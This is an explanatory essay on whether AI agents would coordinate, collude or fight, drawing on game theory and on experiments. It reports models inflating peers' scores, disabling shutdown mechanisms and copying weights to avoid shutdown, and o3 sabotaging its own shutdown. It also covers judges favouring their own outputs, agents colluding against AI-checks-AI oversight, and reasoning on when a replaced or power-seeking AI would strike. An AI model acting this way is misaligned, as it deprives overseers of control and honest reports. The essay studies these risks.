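# Would AI systems coordinate or fight with each other? Mechanisms, experiments, and the human record of coalitions and civil wars

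## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Whether AI systems would coordinate or fight with each other is a question in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. The question concerns AI agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps and can use tools, run code and send messages. Developers today usually build agents on a large language model, and seldom run just one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is cheap, so developers can spread the training cost over millions of running copies.

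Many arguments about AI risk treat all AI systems as a single actor. People ask what "the AI" would do, or count the AIs on one side and the humans on the other. Whether the systems would act as one matters because a million agents with roughly human skills are far more dangerous if they all work together. If they are as divided as people are, each is a potential check on the others, and a company can set one to watch another. Several proposals for making AI safe, including some in which one AI helps people check another's work, rely on the AIs not cooperating. Hammond and colleagues warn that such schemes may fail if the systems learn to work together unnoticed. The question is no longer purely hypothetical, because in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another worked together through a shared message board.

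### Three claims

Someone who says that AIs will coordinate well may mean any of these:

- AIs coordinate with each other better than humans coordinate with each other.
- AIs coordinate with each other better than they coordinate with humans.
- AIs coordinate well enough to act jointly against humans.

At a port, AI agents and human dispatchers might both book berths and cranes for several shipping lines. Two of these schedulers can often both gain by swapping slots. The share of such swaps that they make is a measure of how well they coordinate.

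Suppose that two dispatchers make 60% of the swaps open to them, while two agents make 90%. An agent and a dispatcher also make 90%, because the agent finds and drafts the swap and the dispatcher only has to approve it. Agents then coordinate with each other better than humans do, but no better than they coordinate with humans. Suppose instead that two agents make 60%, the same as two dispatchers, while a mixed pair makes only 30%, because the dispatchers cannot follow the agents' messages and turn most offers down. Agents then coordinate better with each other than with humans, but no better than humans coordinate with each other.

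Even the most favourable figures, 90% among themselves and 30% with humans, don't establish whether the agents could shut down the port together. A swap benefits both sides at once, but a stoppage benefits the agents only if most of them join, and the port will replace any agent that stops alone. Agents that are very good at swapping slots may therefore never stop work. Agents that coordinate no better than dockworkers, on the other hand, might manage a strike, since dockworkers have organised many with no more than the ordinary human ability to coordinate.

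So joint action against humans requires reaching a threshold, which humans partly set, for instance by reading the agents' messages or keeping replacements ready. It also requires a motive, and agents that could shut down the port might not have one.

Three positions recur in the debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, two long-standing writers on AI risk, expect AIs to coordinate. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, predicts that 20 superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, expects AIs to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans now can, for example by merging into one system with a compromise aim. The economist Robin Hanson sees little reason to assume this, and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) he finds it implausible that AIs would naturally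 merge into a single system. Barnett and Paulson broadly share his scepticism about AI unity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, holds that humans could lose power even to AIs that coordinate poorly, much as European conquerors took over territory while fighting one another.

These people are addressing different claims. Dai compares AIs with present-day humans. Yudkowsky predicts whom AIs would work with if they were far more capable than any person. Hanson disputes the idea that AIs would combine so thoroughly that competition among them no longer limited the harm they could do. Someone can think that AIs will make deals more easily than people do and still doubt, as Hanson does, that they would all end up on one side.

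### Which AI systems, and working for whom

The word "AIs" also covers several relationships, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for each of them.

The most closely related AI systems are instances, or running copies, of the same model. They all use the same weights, the numbers set by training, so they start with the same knowledge and dispositions. They differ in their tasks and in what each has read and done since it started.

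Versions of a model are a step further apart because they have had further or different training. Examples are a developer's spring and autumn releases, or a model and a copy of it that a customer has trained further on its own legal files. Two versions usually have much in common, but the extra training may have changed their habits or goals.

Models from different developers are trained separately, with different methods and different instructions about how to behave. They still have more in common than two unrelated species would, because developers train them on much of the same public text.

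AIs may also work for the same owner or for rival owners, and this distinction is independent of the others. Hammond and colleagues use the word "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. One company may put models from three developers to work on a single project, so agents with different makers can share a principal. Two sides in a lawsuit may each hire an instance of the same model, and if both instances do exactly what their principals want, they will fight. Hammond and colleagues therefore stress that aligning every agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals want incompatible things.

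The lawsuit shows why "they have the same goal" is ambiguous. Both instances may have received the same instruction, "Win the case for your client." Their goals are then symmetric, like those of two runners who both want the one gold medal. Hammond and colleagues reserve "identical" for agents that rank all outcomes the same way, like members of a team who can only win the prize together. They observe that this is rare among humans, since even teammates may care about who scores the winning point, and that people can more easily give several AI systems precisely the same goal. Whether training a model and then copying it produces identical goals or merely symmetric ones is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about copies depends on the answer.

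### When the obstacle is temptation

Two agents can fail to act together for different reasons. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard example of each.

The prisoner's dilemma is the better known. It goes back to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners and their sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

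In a version with AI agents, A and B work for different owners and share a computing cluster. Each has promised to use no more than half of it. Cooperating means keeping the promise, and defecting means using more than half. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

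If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, because the game is the same from B's side. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the four payoffs temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0). Any other numbers in the same order give the same dilemma.

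Knowing what the other will do does not help here. If A could see from B's plans that B would keep its promise whatever A did, A would gain 2 by breaking its own. Promises alone do not help either, because making a promise does not change the temptation to break it.

A penalty does help if someone can detect defection and fine the defector more than 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 5 minus the fine, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, and against a defector it yields 1 minus the fine, which is less than the 0 from cooperating.

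The prospect of meeting again can also make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *q*, and that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout brings 3/(1 − *q*) on average. Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Cooperation does at least as well when *q* is at least one half. An agent that runs for a single task and will never deal with the other again lacks this reason to cooperate, unless it cares about what happens to its successors or to its owner's reputation.

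A less familiar remedy matters more for AIs than for people. An agent facing a close copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, so if it cooperates, it can expect the copy to cooperate too. Let *p* be the probability that the two choices match. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and defecting has one of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Hammond and colleagues describe this reasoning, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, and note that AI agents may often meet others very similar to themselves. The objection is that A's choice does not cause B's, so A still gets more by defecting, whatever B is about to do. An agent that accepts this objection will defect even against its own copy.

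### When the obstacle is only knowing what the other will do

Now suppose two agents have lost their connection and can find each other again on either of two servers, north or south. Both servers suit them equally well.

| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes north** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes south** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this table, neither agent can gain by misleading the other or by going back on a plan. But without a message or a habit to guide them, they will pick different servers half the time. Adding agents quickly makes coordination harder. If ten agents each pick one of the two servers at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 512.

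When agents want the same outcome, they can coordinate with a single message in which one agent announces what it will do and the rest follow. Hammond and colleagues explain that the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have no incentive to deviate. The agents need common knowledge of the meeting place, which means that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A shared convention, such as driving on the right, can coordinate people without a message, even if they never speak to each other.

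Conventions can also clash, as Hammond and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They trained two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old at the time. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Another model described traffic scenes to both, and each chose what its car would do. The two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the experimenters deliberately trained the models to clash, the failure rate doesn't show how often such clashes arise in practice. But the experiment does show that two versions of one model can get in each other's way, even with a common aim, when they cannot agree on a side first.

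The two tables call for different evidence. Hammond and colleagues expect failures among agents with the same aims to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect this when agents' aims differ. Greater capability may even make the results worse in that case, because a more capable agent is also better at exploiting the others. A demonstration that a thousand agents can split up a software project in minutes is therefore good evidence that they can agree on who does what, but weak evidence that any of them would keep a promise it would gain by breaking.

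### Cooperation against someone else

Four words that sound alike need separate definitions. Agents coordinate when they fit their actions together, whether or not their aims agree. Two drivers racing for the last parking space still coordinate by keeping to the same side of the road. Agents cooperate when they act for a joint gain even though each could do better by letting the others down, as in the top left cell of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents looking for a server coordinate but do not cooperate in this sense, because neither has given anything up.

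Collusion is cooperation among some agents against the interests of others. For example, pricing programs at two rival petrol stations might both keep prices high. Each could win customers by undercutting the other, so the programs are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, at motorists' expense. Hammond and colleagues use the word more widely, for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including cases where the agents' interests already align and neither is tempted to defect. The difference matters when trying to break up collusion. A reward for informing on the other gives a petrol-station program, or its owner, a reason to defect. The same reward may have no effect on two agents that want the same forbidden outcome and don't care about anything the reward can buy.

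A coalition is a group of agents with separate aims that act together against outsiders. Its members have to agree on how to divide what they win, and each may later do better with other partners. A million AI instances with truly identical aims would not be a coalition in this sense, because they would only have to settle who does what.

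## Whether copies of one model are on the same side

People who expect AI instances to share their aims usually give the same reason: the instances are copies. Their argument has four steps.

1. Instances of one model have the same weights.
2. Agents with the same weights have the same dispositions, so they respond alike to the same situation.
3. Agents with the same dispositions have the same aims.
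4. Agents with the same aims act as one.

If every step held, a developer with a million running instances would in effect be running one very large agent. The last step is the easiest to accept, since agents with identical aims face only practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of keeping them all informed, but there are problems with the earlier steps.

### What copies have in common

The first step is true by definition, but it covers only instances of a single model. The researcher Matthew Barnett, who doubts that AIs would unite against humans, points out that rival projects will train their models separately. Developers also train each base model further for different uses, so even AIs from the same training run will differ. Some versions may have reason to fight each other, for instance when a newer one is about to replace an older one. Still, groups of true copies could be very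 large. If one company supplied a third of all AI labour and used a single version for most of it, that version might have millions of instances.

Copies of one model share the same weights, which determine how the model tends to respond to a given input, but they get different inputs. Two instances on opposite sides of a lawsuit, for example, fight because they share the disposition to serve whoever gave the instructions. Even identical inputs don't guarantee identical choices, because language models normally pick their words partly at random. If a model breaks a certain kind of promise one time in ten, two instances facing the same temptation may choose differently even though they share that tendency.

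Paulson, another sceptic, adds that if similar training were enough to give agents similar aims, humans should share aims even more than AIs do, because humans are more alike. Yet humans fight each other. This is a good argument against expecting models from different developers to take the same side because they were trained alike. It is weaker for exact copies, which are more alike than any two people.

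### Aims that refer to their holder

The third step can fail even when two copies are exactly alike. Philosophers call words such as "I" and "my" indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them. An aim is indexical if it refers to its holder in this way. Copying an agent with an indexical aim produces a second agent that wants something for itself, so the two have symmetric goals rather than identical ones, like the two runners who both want the gold medal.

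Suppose a company gives two instances, A and B, the same hard math problem with the instruction "Solve this problem." Each needs a powerful computer to finish, and only one is free tonight. A has made more progress, so it has an 80% chance of success with the computer, while B has a 50% chance. The table shows the chance that each aim is fulfilled.

| Who gets the computer | A's aim: "I solve it" | B's aim: "I solve it" | Either's aim: "It gets solved" |
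|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If both instances want the problem solved, both want A to have the computer, and B will let A use it without being paid or threatened. If each wants to be the one who solves it, they are rivals for the computer, even though they have the same weights and received the same instruction.

The aims also affect what the instances have reason to tell each other. Under the shared aim, neither gains from a false report, so if B wrongly believes it is ahead, the two can compare their progress and correct the mistake. Under the indexical aim, B has a reason to exaggerate its progress, and A has a reason to doubt B's reports.

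*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, applies this to AI companies' fear that a model might "escape" by copying its weights to an outside server. If the model's aims are indexical, the outside copy is a separate agent, and its success or failure would not matter to the original, which is still where it was. The original would therefore have much less reason to smuggle out its weights.

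Ordinary training may not determine which kind of aim a model ends up with. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its answer passes a test. The model would earn the reward whether its aim was to have its own answer pass, to get the user's problem solved, or to carry out its instructions. These aims lead to the same behaviour as long as a single instance works on each task, but they lead to different behaviour when copies meet and only one of them can have what it needs.

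Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran an experiment in which three instances of the same model had four hours to move the same software to a new programming language, a different one for each instance. None knew at the start that the others existed (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). According to *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on the experiment, the instances took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and escalated. Having the same weights didn't put these copies on the same side. But their instructions conflicted from the start, so the clash may reflect only a shared habit of finishing the assigned job. Copies can also do the opposite, as in the July 2026 incident, when some agents gave up their own task for the group.

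### Cooperation between selfish copies

Two copies with indexical aims might still cooperate, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. If their choices match with probability *p* in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected payoff is 3*p* for cooperating and 5 − 4*p* for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* is above about 71%. At 90%, cooperating yields 2.7 and defecting 1.4, while at 60%, cooperating yields 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

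Evidential decision theory accepts this calculation because it ranks acts by how well things can be expected to go, given that the agent performs them. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and it underlies the objection that A's choice does not cause the copy's. It uses the same probability that the copy cooperates whether A is considering cooperation or defection, so defecting comes out ahead however high that probability is.

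Defenders of the evidential view point out that pairs of copies that follow it get 3 each, while pairs that follow the causal view get 1 each. Causal theorists answer that the first pairs do better because each agent has a cooperative partner, and that either agent would have got 5 by defecting against that partner. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Several newer proposals, known as logical decision theories, also recommend cooperating with an exact copy. They tell an agent to choose as though it were determining the result of the reasoning it shares with its copy.

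The 71% threshold applies only when each agent's choice is evidence about the other's, and two agents can make the same choice most of the time without meeting that condition. Suppose every instance of a model is known to cooperate 90% of the time, independently of what its partner does. Two instances will then choose alike in 82% of encounters (0.9² + 0.1²). But an instance that defects still has a 90% chance of meeting a cooperator, so an evidential reasoner would defect here too, because defecting is worth 4.6 on average and cooperating only 2.7.

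The argument works only if A learns something new from its own choice about how the copy will choose. That can happen when A doesn't yet know how its model behaves in such a situation and finds out by deciding. An instance with a long record of its model's past choices would learn much less from making its own choice. So better self-knowledge might weaken this reason to cooperate.

The threshold also rises with the reward for defecting alone. If a lone defector got 20 instead of 5, the copies would have to match with a probability of at least 20/22, or about 91%. The argument also requires the two agents to face much the same choice. If one instance guards a server and another tries to break into it, neither can learn much about the other from its own inclinations.

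### Copies that work for different people

Barnett also sees no strong argument that an AI would automatically side with its copies, and thinks it plausible that AIs will have indexical aims. Paulson supports a similar doubt with a thought experiment. Another participant in the debate had imagined AI as billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, made by scanning his brain and working all over the world. What would happen if the copies decided that it would be better if they were in charge?

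Paulson doubts that the copies would decide anything collectively, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is not trivial. Paulson expects most of them to end up working with or for some group of humans, probably the group that created them or the one they worked with most closely. If one copy spent years at a hospital and another at a bank, they would have different friends and projects, and each would have more to lose by abandoning its colleagues than it could expect to gain from a stranger with the same early memories.

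The example is strong because the copies start out identical and drift apart anyway. It fits present language models less well, because many instances run for minutes or hours and have little time to form attachments. But an instance may have a principal from the start, if the first lines of its instructions name one.

People who expect copies to stay on the same side have two main replies. The first is that a developer can train a model once and distribute the result to millions of instances, which removes any drift that had built up in their weights. No human organisation can do this to its members. But identical copies can still serve different principals. If the developer trains the model to obey whichever principal it serves, the update will make all the copies equally willing to oppose one another.

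Still, developers may change how they train agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many multi-agent systems have relied on elaborate prompts, and predicts that developers will instead train agents to work together. Rewarding a whole team for its result would favour aims like "the problem gets solved" over "I solve it". That would strengthen the third step of the argument, at least for copies on the same team.

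The second reply is that copies are unusually good at predicting each other. This helps most when they only need to know what the other will do. If the two agents that had to pick the same server are instances of a model that picks north 95% of the time, they will meet about 90% of the time without exchanging a message, instead of half the time. The same similarity hurts when copies should do different things, such as taking different halves of a job, because both tend to choose the same half. They then need something to tell them apart, such as an assigned number. In a prisoner's dilemma, prediction helps only if the agent reasons evidentially or can make its own choice depend on what it predicts.

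### Whether models recognise their own kind

An agent can favour other agents for being its copies only if it can tell which ones are. Sometimes a prompt or a file identifies the other agent. Otherwise, it would have to recognise its own model from what the other agent writes.

Studies of whether models can recognise their own text have had mixed results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three earlier ones. Panickssery and colleagues found that models have some ability to tell their own text from that of humans and other models, and that further training can make them very good at it. Laine and colleagues found that some models did clearly better than chance. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability. When asked to pick out their own answer, models chose the one that seemed best.

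*Know Thyself?* (2025) likewise reports poor results on tests that included asking models whether they had written a given text. When guessing which model had written a text, they heavily favoured the GPT and Claude families. The researchers repeated the tests with a list of every model that could have written the texts, in case the models had failed only because they didn't know the candidates, but accuracy hardly improved.

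But a model might carry information about authorship that it does not report when asked. Users can sometimes insert words at the start of a model's answer as though the model had written them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) presents evidence that models with further training after the initial stage carry an internal signal that the inserted text is not their own, perhaps because they have learned their own style.

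Such a signal could in principle help an instance recognise a copy, since a copy writes in the same style. The study leaves open how the signal behaves when a model's own words are mixed with large amounts of other text, such as files and tool output, as they usually are when the model works as an agent. Recognising a style also doesn't by itself give an instance a reason to help whoever writes in it.

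### Whether they favour it

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models associate their own names with good things, but the preference attached to whichever model they took themselves to be at that moment. If that holds more generally, whoever writes the prompt could influence which models an instance favours without changing the weights. The study also raises the possibility that the models were only playing a role the researchers had given them.

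Favouritism in grading matters to companies that use one AI to check another's work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models judged answers from twelve models, including their own, against a list of criteria. The researchers measured self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that judges favoured their own work. Judges may do this simply because they like text that seems familiar, so the researchers compared answers that the judges found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable answers, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

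They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for judges' own answers that they recognised, and lower for their own answers that they didn't. That looks like favouritism towards their own kind, but the judges may instead have guessed that an answer was theirs because they rated it highly, much as the models in Davidson's study did. Either way, a generous grade doesn't show that a judge would give up anything for a copy.

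*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied behaviour closer to that. It put five models from different developers into seven settings with other AI agents and measured whether the models acted as if the others' welfare mattered. For example, a model could support an agent that expressed distress, or build safeguards for the models it was experimenting on. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most regard overall. It and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro treated instances of their own model family better than those of other families.

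Opus 4.8 also helped more when it had to give up less to do so. So some current models may prefer their own family, but not strongly enough to make a real sacrifice for it. Cassel and colleagues call what they measured "apparent regard". A model that shares resources with another might care about it, or might be copying how considerate assistants behave in the texts it learned from.

### Whether they protect other models

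The most dramatic results come from tests in which a model could stop another from being shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a study by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two Californian universities. They placed each of seven models in a fictional AI company, where it had to grade another agent's work or look after the server that held the other agent's weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the other agent would be shut down. The prompt did not tell the model to prevent this.

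All seven models protected the other agent to some degree. They raised its scores above the threshold for shutdown, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of runs when the files described the other agent as a good past partner. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted openly, refusing the task and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. The presence of another agent also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs with another agent and in 1% without.

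A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, retested five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed that models protect other agents, and that in most scenarios they do so more when the past relationship was good. The exact rates are less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got results that differed from its published ones when it retested Gemini 3 Flash in its own unchanged setup.

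In the replication, the researchers also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job if the score was too low, keeping the history of the relationship the same. Across four models, they found no significant difference between the protection given to the human and to the AI. This counts against the idea that the models were standing up for AIs as a group. It doesn't rule out a modest preference for AIs, because with 50 runs on each side and rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference for a single model is about 20 percentage points.

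Song told Kahn that her team does not know what drives the behaviour. Their possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training and a genuine wish to preserve others. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that in 99% of the runs in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and offered a justification. The model was therefore not simply confused about its task, but the justification it gave may not have been what caused the behaviour.

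A newer study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford had agents monitor another system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which relays a report in the German newspaper *Bild*. One agent said that switching off the other system would be comparable to murder if its memory or identity would be lost. That comparison could come from concern for the other system, or from the many stories in which people say such things about machines.

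None of these shutdown results shows that a model protects its own copies more than anyone else. *How to Count AIs* describes an older experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, that bears more directly on how a model regards its copies. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the researchers told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers added that the computer held the only copy of the model and that it would never run again after the shutdown.

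An agent that cared only about its own run should not mind whether other copies exist, so the last result may mean that these models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves. But the added sentence also made the shutdown sound far more final, and a model that had learned how fictional characters react to such news might resist more for that reason alone.

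## Why agents that would gain from peace still fight

AI systems with different aims do not have to fight over them. Fighting destroys things the winner would want to keep, such as soldiers and cities in a war between states, or data and working servers in a contest between AIs. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand to the outcome they could expect on average from fighting, and avoid the destruction. Explaining a fight therefore requires explaining why the two sides made no deal, as well as how their aims conflicted.

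The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most of the usual explanations of war don't explain why states fight when a deal would leave both sides better off. The lack of a world government, for example, explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose to. The argument that two AIs must fight to the end because each wants all the world's resources has the same gap, since they could split the resources instead.

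### The range of possible deals

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, both want a cluster of computers worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins the whole cluster with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins.

A can expect *p* − *a* from fighting, so it prefers any larger share to a fight. B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. If a deal gives A a share *x*, B keeps 1 − *x*, so B prefers the deal whenever *x* is below *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This bargaining range has width *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever fighting destroys or uses up anything of value.

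If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize and B the rest. A 60–40 split leaves each side 0.1 better off than it would expect to be after a fight, so neither has a reason to attack.

The result depends on what the two sides value. Fearon assumes that each side likes a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. An AI running a calculation that needs every machine in the cluster would not fit this assumption. A 60% share would be useless to it, so it would rather fight. Fearon doubts that many state leaders have preferred such gambles, since they usually want to keep what they have, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. This is less reassuring about AIs, because their preferences come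 from training.

An agent may also want its rival to lose. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* points out that training could instil such spite in AGIs (AI systems with broadly human abilities). If developers score agents relative to their opponents, an agent can raise its score by harming the others, even if it loses something itself. A spiteful agent values the damage to the other side, which offsets part of its own losses from fighting and so narrows the bargaining range.

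The rules of an experiment can also remove the reason for peace. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models playing a war game made 14 peace proposals and accepted only one. But a win scored 3 points, while peace gave each side 1, so a victory produced more points in total than peace. If a loss scored nothing, a model with an even chance of winning could expect 1.5 points from fighting. Refusing peace was often the better choice, so the refusals are weak evidence that language models cannot bargain.

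### When one side knows something the other doesn't

Now suppose that A's chance of winning is 0.7 and A knows this, while B thinks it is 0.4. The costs are still 0.1 each. A will not take less than 0.6, and B will not concede more than 0.5, so no division satisfies both. Yet given the true odds, any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 would leave both better off than fighting. In general, a deal is impossible when A's estimate of its own chances exceeds B's estimate of them by more than the two costs combined. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2, so A would only have to raise B's estimate above 0.5 to make a deal possible.

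B has little reason to believe A's claim of a 70% chance, because A would claim the same if its real chance were 40%, to get a better offer. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected some bluster from Russia and gave the warning little weight. A government can make a warning more believable by doing something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops. But according to Fearon, such steps can convince the other side because they bring a real risk of war.

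A side can also weaken itself by proving its strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not explain its plan without helping Russia prepare. This problem could be acute for AIs that fight by hacking. If A's advantage is knowing of a flaw in B's software, showing B the flaw allows B to fix it.

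Two sides that agree on who would probably win can still fight, because one doesn't know how much fighting would hurt the other. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. Both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and that fighting would do A 0.1 of harm, but A knows only that the harm to B is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3. A makes a single demand, which B accepts unless fighting would be better for B. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only when its harm from fighting would be 0.3. Half the time A gets 0.9, and half the time it fights and expects 0.5, for an average of 0.7. That is more than 0.65, so A does better on average with the larger demand, even though it leads to a fight half the time.

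AIs might be better than states at proving such things. Clifton suggests that two AIs could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other, with the copies reporting back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. One AI could then learn how much the other minded a fight without learning where it was weak. If proof is easy and safe to give, even reluctant agents may have to offer it. The strongest agent gains by proving its strength. Everyone then infers that any agent that offers no proof is weaker, so the next strongest has a reason to offer proof too, and so on.

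But this ability may come too late. Clifton notes that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine one another or build successors that others can examine. An agent that spends time making itself easier to inspect may fall behind one that doesn't. With very complex systems, simulations that need a lot of computing power may be the only way to learn how hard they would fight. So the information problem should ease as AIs get better at examining each other, but it could be at its worst when they first become able to do serious damage.

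### When power is about to shift

Two sides can know everything relevant about each other and still fight if one of them will later have a reason to break a peace deal. This is called a commitment problem, and a change in relative power is one possible cause.

Suppose the cluster is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If A and B fight, the winner keeps it from then on, so a fight this year decides who holds it in both years. A loses the same amount, *a*, by fighting in either year. A's chance of winning is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ next year, and *p*₂ is lower because B is improving faster.

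If A attacks now, it can expect 2*p*₁ − *a*. If it waits, the most that B can give it this year is the whole cluster, worth 1. Next year, B only has to offer A what A could expect from fighting then, which is *p*₂ − *a*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *p*₂ − *a*. A attacks now if 2*p*₁ − *a* is greater than 1 + *p*₂ − *a*, or more simply, if

2*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1.

A's losses from fighting don't affect its choice between attacking now and waiting, because they lower both sums equally. A suffers them if it fights this year, and if it waits, B can offer it that much less next year because A will accept less to avoid fighting then. Fearon's own version has infinitely many rounds and gives later ones less weight, and in that version high losses do make an early attack less attractive.

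With a cost of 0.1, two cases come out as follows.

| A's chance of winning | 2*p*₁ − *p*₂ | A's payoff from attacking now | A's best payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, falling to 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.8, falling to 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If A's chance of winning will fall only to 0.7, B can keep the peace by giving A a little over 90% of the cluster this year and 60% next year. If it will fall to 0.3, A attacks.

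Even in that case, both would prefer a deal in which B lets A have 80% of the cluster in both years, which would be worth 1.6 to A and 0.4 to B. If B's cost of fighting is also 0.1, fighting now would bring them only 1.5 and 0.3. But next year B could cut A's share to 20%, and A would do no better by fighting then. Even if B sincerely wants to avoid a fight this year, it may be unable to make a believable promise about next year. A therefore attacks now to avoid having to accept the smaller share later, even if B would never attack.

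Fear of this kind influenced German leaders in 1914. They saw Russia's army growing and expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this alone started the war. He thinks it made Germany more willing to take risks that also had other causes.

AI development could produce such shifts often. A model facing replacement by a newer version may be in the position shown in the first row of the table. Suppose a developer dislikes some of a model's aims and trains a new version with different ones. The new version will soon have better training, more computing power and the developer's support. If the older version cares about what happens after it is gone, it must either act before the newer one overtakes it or accept whatever the newer one leaves it.

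New rivals from other developers could create similar pressure. An AI that hopes to seize power may get stronger by waiting, but other AIs with other aims keep arriving. Suppose its chance of defeating humans doubles every year, while the number of AIs that would then compete for control triples, each equally likely to win. Its chance of ending up in control falls by a third each year, so it does best to try at once, however poor the odds. The AIs that improve most slowly would have the most reason to attack early, and their failed attempts would warn people about the others.

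This reasoning depends on strong assumptions. The AI must have aims that extend well beyond its current task, and it must get little or nothing from a rival's victory. The AIs must also be unable to make binding deals. Otherwise, a newer version that expected sabotage could offer to pursue part of the older version's aim.

Fast progress doesn't cause the problem either, unless it greatly changes the agents' relative strength. If A and B both become ten times as capable, A's chance of winning may not change. In this model, an agent whose chance of winning is 0.8 attacks only if that chance will fall below 0.6, so B could also keep the peace by slowing its own growth. European states once did something similar when those that gained territory let their rivals make gains too.

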